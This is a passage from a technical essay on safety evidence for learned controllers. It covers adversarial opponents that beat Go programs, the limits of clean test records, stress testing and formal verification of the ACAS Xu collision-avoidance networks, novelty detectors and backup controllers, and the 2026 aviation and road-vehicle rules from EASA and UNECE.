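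*When Actions Disappear* (2026) provides a little evidence from simpler games. An attacker that removed some of an agent's available actions did more harm when the agent trained by self-play than when it faced a fixed opponent, although losing an action is very different from misjudging a position.

Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play doesn't fully explain the weakness. To save computing, they trained their full-sized networks on a million games between strong human players rather than through self-play, yet the CNN was still highly vulnerable to the ring attack. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the weakness may come from training on too few games in which a ring matters. But that doesn't fully explain it either, because the defended programs had practised with many rings and still lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the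 fault lies in deep learning more generally.

### What a trained opponent measures

Let R(π, c) be the share of games that program π wins against opponent c. Any opponent c* that the attacker finds puts an upper limit on the program's worst case:

$$\min_{c} R(\pi,c) \le R(\pi,c^*).$$

KataGo won about 3% of its games against Wang and colleagues' ring-builder at 4,096 visits, so its worst-case win rate at that setting is at most about 3%. Its average win rate against ordinary opponents would not have revealed this weakness. People had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before them.

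A failed attack doesn't show that a program is robust. In the last row of the table, the separately trained opponent won only 4% of its games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits, but the final opponent from the nine rounds won 59% against the same program with the same amount of search. Someone who had tried only the separately trained opponent might have wrongly concluded that enough search made the program safe.

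For this reason, Tseng and colleagues also measure how much computing an attacker needs. They add a comparison with people, under which a program is not robust if a person of ordinary skill could take over at the right moment and reliably avoid its mistake. None of the programs they tested meets that standard, because an amateur can defend against all these attacks.

### Controllers that face no opponent

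A drone flying in wind has no opponent searching for the conditions its policy handles worst. Without an opponent, a controller's chance of failure depends on how often bad conditions occur, and a weakness as rare as KataGo's might never matter. It can still matter when there are many machines and one failure can kill. If a fault appeared once in ten million hours of driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars on the road at all times would meet it about every four days. Some controllers also face people who might deliberately try to make them fail, for example by placing a misleading object in front of a car.

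A trained adversary can still be useful for testing. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) uses one to supply false sensor readings to a wind turbine controller. However, the results are harder to interpret than in Go. Every attack on KataGo consisted of legal moves, so any real opponent could repeat it. An adversary that controls a simulator's wind, friction or sensors may find a failure that could never happen outside the simulator, so engineers have to decide which conditions are realistic before counting the failure against the policy.

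The Go results also test only one way attention might help, which is in handling unfamiliar states. The ring attack takes the program into such states, and attention alone was not enough to defend against it. The results don't show whether attention helps a controller ignore scenery or detect a hidden load, because a Go program observes the whole board exactly and the rules never change.

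## Showing that a collision-avoidance controller is safe

The makers of an aircraft controller need good evidence that it is safe before anyone relies on it, whereas researchers can look for a Go program's weaknesses by letting it lose. The makers can test the controller, search for its failures, prove facts about its network, or add protection that acts during flight. Much of what we know about these methods comes from work on ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

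### A score table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, both speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories. Four are turns to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the fifth, "clear of conflict", means that no turn is needed.

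The developers computed this policy with dynamic programming, not deep reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming needs a model of how aircraft move and computes a score for every action in every state of a grid, with no trial and error. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a smaller version with 120 million states. It still took up over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce its scores in about a thousandth of the space.

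This was difficult because when the best two advisories have close scores, a small error can reverse their order. A network trained with an ordinary squared-error loss reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss that gave more weight to errors that could change the order raised this to 90–94%. Julian and colleagues then divided the table among 45 small, fully connected networks to make the system fast enough.

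In 10 million simulated encounters, the table had 1.472 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, the first set of small networks had 1.846, and the final set had 1.451. The final networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions in total than the table, which is within the range of chance, so on average they were about as safe as the table.

ACAS Xu is a good stand-in for learned controllers because its networks score each action and the system takes the best one, as in value-based reinforcement learning. Any such network, however it was trained, might behave badly between the states someone has checked. ACAS Xu is an easy case because each network has only five inputs and its training data covered the whole grid, whereas the simulated walkers had practised only in a narrow range of states. The networks have no attention layers, and the analyses below concern early prototypes of them.

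### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 20 clean flights, which some of the drones achieved, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, while after 3,000 it is at most about 0.1%.

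If the target is one failure in a billion hours and each hour counts as a trial, the controller needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand aircraft would take 342 years. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers retrain the network, the hours already flown are evidence about a different controller.

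The same calculation applies to cars, though the target is less strict. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts the benchmark for human drivers at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match it. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 would take six weeks. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years.

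Larger fleets accumulate miles faster, but they drive most of those miles after the public has begun to use the vehicles. Evidence about common events also takes far fewer miles to gather than evidence about rare ones. The human benchmark is 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to match it. A company can therefore have good evidence about crashes long before it has any about deaths.

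### The untested 1%

The bound applies only to the distribution of conditions in the tests. Suppose 99% of a controller's service resembles the tests and the other 1% involves conditions the tests never included. In the worst case, the controller always fails in that 1%. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is then 1.1% after 3,000 clean trials and 1.0001% after 3 million, and no number of clean trials can bring it below 1%.

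Performance dropped sharply when Mallak and Maalouf moved their most robust driving policy from rural roads to urban streets, so the worst case may not be too pessimistic.

When the tests include every condition but in the wrong proportions, the bound needs a correction. Let t(c) be how often context c occurs in testing, d(c) how often it occurs in deployment, and f(c) the probability of failure there. The failure rate in deployment is

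$$F_{d} = \int \frac{d(c)}{t(c)}\, f(c)\, t(c)\, dc \;\le\; W F_{t}, \qquad W = \max_c \frac{d(c)}{t(c)},$$

where F_t is the failure rate in testing. For example, if 5% of the test hours but 20% of the service hours are at night, the ratio is 4 for night and 0.84 for day, so W is 4. A test record that guarantees a failure rate below 0.1% then guarantees only 0.4% in service, because all the failures might happen at night.

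If a condition occurs in deployment but never in testing, t(c) is zero and W is infinite. The bound then guarantees nothing, and more of the same tests won't help. Engineers can instead account for the untested conditions separately. If those conditions make up a share u of deployment, the bound becomes W F_t + u, where W is calculated over the remaining conditions. This is how the 1% arises. Both formulas require engineers to know how often each condition will occur in service, which they can't know for conditions nobody has thought of.

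The same problem affects simulated encounters between aircraft, which come from statistical models of how aircraft have flown. If delivery drones fill the same airspace and fly differently, even 10 million simulated encounters without a collision would not guarantee that the controller can avoid the drones.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random tests spend most of their time on encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause a failure, much like the opponents trained against Go programs, but it prefers failures that are likely to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let the agent choose the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's manoeuvres. With s for the simulator's state and x for a disturbance, its reward is

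$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a fixed bonus and d is how far the aircraft were from a collision at their closest. The last term favours likely disturbances, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one collision requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires two with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.01. The first sequence has a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.0081, so the agent receives a larger reward for the second.

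Lee and colleagues applied this to a prototype of ACAS Xa, a related system for crewed aircraft that advises pilots to climb or descend. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found 18 with a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others happened only when a pilot first did the opposite of the advisory, which pilots rarely do.

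The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the agent then chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS Xa had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than the system it was designed to replace. Engineers can use the search to see how the remaining near-collisions could happen and which deserve attention first. Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the search that runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one. This version would suit testing a compressed network, since it could find collisions that the original table avoids.

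In the other 82 encounters, the search found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues note that either none was reachable from that starting position or the search missed it. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives an example of searches missing failures. Koren and Kochenderfer simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road, without using the distance between them to guide the search. In some of these scenarios, a method that explores better found a failure when other reinforcement-learning methods could not. They point out that rewarding likely disturbances can even steer a search away from failures, which are usually unlikely.

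### Proving what one network outputs

Formal verification can rule out a failure for every input in a range, including untested ones. It is feasible for ACAS Xu's networks because their parts are simple. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Once we know which units are passing their input through, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest outputs.

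Suppose a network has one input x, which lies between −1 and 4, and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). We can prove that the output never exceeds 5 for any of these infinitely many inputs by checking two cases. If x is 0 or more, the output is x, which is at most 4. If x is negative, the output is also x, which is below 0.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking them all. It looks for an input that would violate a stated property, starting with a rough solution in which some units break the ReLU rule. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Often, it needed to split only about 10% of the units. If no violating input exists, the property holds everywhere in the chosen range.

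Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined range of situations with the intruder directly ahead. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. When they checked another property, they found an input for which a network's advisory disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The program ran out of time on some questions, including whether one network could ever advise a strong turn when the vertical separation was large.

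The program rounds numbers in its arithmetic. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but say that this does not fully guarantee the results. The larger limitation is that each proof concerns a single output. It can establish that the network advises a turn when an intruder is ahead, but not that the turn is early or sharp enough, or that the next advisory won't undo it.

### Working backwards from a collision

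To find out whether the aircraft actually avoid each other, one has to analyse the whole loop of advisories and movements. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by starting from the collisions:

1. Round every position, speed and heading to a grid before it reaches the network, so that the number of possible inputs is finite.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into small regions. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
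3. For each region and advisory, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. Run the networks on those earlier states and discard the ones in which they would have given a different advisory.
5. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the region unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. The second result is a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.
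6. Replay that path without the rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid.

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the system was safe, but the method usually found a near-collision in under a minute. When they replayed the near-collisions with the original networks, those networks failed too. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but it could not get clear in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A controller can prevent many collisions on average and still cause some that would not have happened without it.

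A third case suggests a fault in how the angle to the intruder is encoded. Seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale.

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations with aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches of the same size with aircraft whose altitudes were converging. Speeds in the table are in feet per second.

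| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 1.5 million random runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a random failure | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a failure found backwards | 882 | 964 |

With converging altitudes, the 100 batches produced only seven near-collisions, so at least 93 batches had none. Anyone who had run one of those batches could have correctly claimed a failure rate below 2 in a million for starts drawn that way, without learning that certain starts always lead to a near-collision. A good average also hid the periodic loops that Cyranka and colleagues proved exist for a simulated pendulum.

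Bak and Tran also used the method to prove, in 32 minutes, that the rounded system never allows a near-collision when the aircraft flies within a narrower range of speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. To benefit from this proof, an operator would have to install the rounding as well as the networks.

These results assume perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. They also rely on checking for collisions only once per second. The system failed even under ideal conditions, which makes the failures more convincing. But the proof of safety is weaker because a real intruder may turn and a real sensor may be wrong.

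### Proofs for attention layers

Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it would also work with attention layers, but it depends on the network having few inputs. A Procgen image contains 12,288 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible images. Verifying a controller that uses a camera requires reasoning about the network's layers, as Katz and colleagues' method does.

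Attention makes this harder because its softmax is curved and each weight depends on every score, whereas a ReLU has just two straight pieces. Verification tools therefore usually compute a range guaranteed to contain each value in the network and pass these ranges from layer to layer. If the ranges grow too wide, the tool can't complete the proof even when the property is true.

In the braking example, the pedestrian, parked car and billboard had scores of 3, 1 and 0 after division and values of 10, 2 and 0, which gave an output of 8.67. If sensor error could shift each score by up to 0.5, braking would be weakest when the pedestrian's score was as low as possible and the other two were as high as possible, giving an output of 7.14. Braking would be strongest in the reverse case, with an output of 9.46. The largest and smallest outputs always occur when every score is at one end of its range,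 so they can be calculated exactly.

*Vertex-Softmax (2026)* uses exact optimisation of this kind on small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. With 16 patches per image, it proved that small changes to the pixels could not alter the answer in 77.8% of cases, compared with 20.3% for an established method. For a network that distinguished all ten digits, it proved this in only 12.9% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the established method, even though the allowed changes were smaller.

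Verifiers still cannot handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with two vision transformers that classify small photographs. Its designers gave them far fewer layers and attention heads than usual because such models are so hard to verify. The same benchmark appeared in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

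These networks are image classifiers, not controllers, and the property to be proved is that tiny changes to an image do not alter its label. Such a proof would not cover a new street or a recoloured road, which change far more of the image. It also would not cover how a controller and its environment affect each other in a closed loop. For a robot policy with billions of parameters, the practical options are testing and protection during operation.

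### Alarms and backup controllers

A novelty detector runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when conditions no longer resemble training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the purpose as allowing a contingency action before harm occurs. One common design, an ensemble, trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty, since training makes their outputs agree only on familiar inputs. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of measuring uncertainty in altered environments and found that ensembles detected the changes best.

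*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, and found that no detector was best for all of them. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Measuring how unusual the current state was worked best for detecting a stuck engine control. A different detector was strongest on changes to the physics, but it involved a trade-off with response speed.

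Detection results are also easy to inflate. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing forward and backward predictions of the agent's movements helps detect novelty. A strict test, which compared novel and normal moments from the same point in an episode, showed no demonstrable benefit. A looser pilot test would have made the gain from one part of the method look ten times as large. Matching the times matters partly because the end of any episode looks different from its beginning, so a detector can score well just by distinguishing late moments from early ones.

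Even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of flights involve something new, and a detector catches 90% of those but also goes off on 5% of ordinary flights. In 10,000 flights, it would give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of alarms would be real. Operators might learn to ignore it. If engineers make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more of the novel flights.

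If every alarm led to a safe outcome, this detector would improve the guarantee tenfold, reducing the untested 1% to 0.1%. However, it would have to catch 90% of the novelty that nobody had anticipated, and engineers can measure its detection rate only on the kinds of novelty they have thought to create.

An alarm is useful only if a safer backup can take over. A car can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft or a two-legged robot in mid-stride can't. The backup also needs enough time. If two aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second and the backup needs 20 seconds to turn clear, it must take over while they are still 20,000 feet apart. Each second of delay in the detector adds 1,000 feet to that distance.

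A stronger design keeps the aircraft safe without needing to recognise novelty. Engineers first find a set S of states from which a simple backup controller provably keeps the aircraft safe and within S. Before each action, a checker predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to. If that state is in S, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup acts. An aircraft that starts in S therefore stays there however badly the policy behaves, so the policy's network can be any size and can use attention.

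The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the checker's physics model and sensors. If the aircraft responds more slowly than the model predicts, or the sensor reports the intruder in the wrong place, the checker may approve a turn that leads to a collision. The set S may also be too small to be useful. In Bak and Tran's example of the slow aircraft and the fast intruder, a backup that took over at the limit of the system's range might already be too late, so they suggest extending that range.

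### What regulators ask for

Regulators do not rely on any one of these methods. In Europe, detailed rules for learned components in aviation are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first set of specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the specifications cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

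In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that added reinforcement learning to its technical guidance, along with "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An unmanned aircraft that turned by itself on a network's advice would probably count as advanced automation. The draft was open for comment until August and is not binding.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out the evidence it looks for. An applicant should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent them. Tests should include abnormal and extreme cases as well as normal ones, and the applicant should show that the model generalises and is robust. After deployment, someone has to watch for declining performance and for data that drift from those used in development. Defining the operating conditions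 partly addresses the untested 1%, because it establishes where the test results stop applying. The paper does not specify a number of test hours or a method of proof.

Researchers have begun to apply this approach to collision avoidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) used a process based on EASA's guidelines to define the operating conditions of a system compressed into neural networks, in more detail than earlier definitions for the same use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapted AMLAS, a method designed for supervised learning, because it did not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and demonstrated the new version on a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without colliding.

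Road-vehicle rules are further along. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other requirements in the proposed global regulation: a company-wide safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release. The drafts rely more on these elements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

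This flexibility lets a manufacturer combine weak kinds of evidence, such as road miles, searches for failures and a verified backup. The authority must then judge whether the argument has a gap. A fixed test would also miss conditions that its designers had overlooked.

If a controller kept training in service, every kind of safety evidence would be harder to use. Each change to the weights creates a new policy, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply and earlier tests show only how a similar policy behaved. In its September paper, EASA asks how developers will control changes and detect problems after deployment, but it sets no separate rules for a controller that keeps learning. For road vehicles, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 to regulate AI through a company's processes for developing, checking and monitoring its models. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs,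 this would avoid re-approving each model update. By Kalra's estimate, a fleet of 10,000 cars driving nonstop would need six weeks to show that it matches the human benchmark for deaths, so a company with that fleet that updated its network every week would never collect enough miles on any one version.
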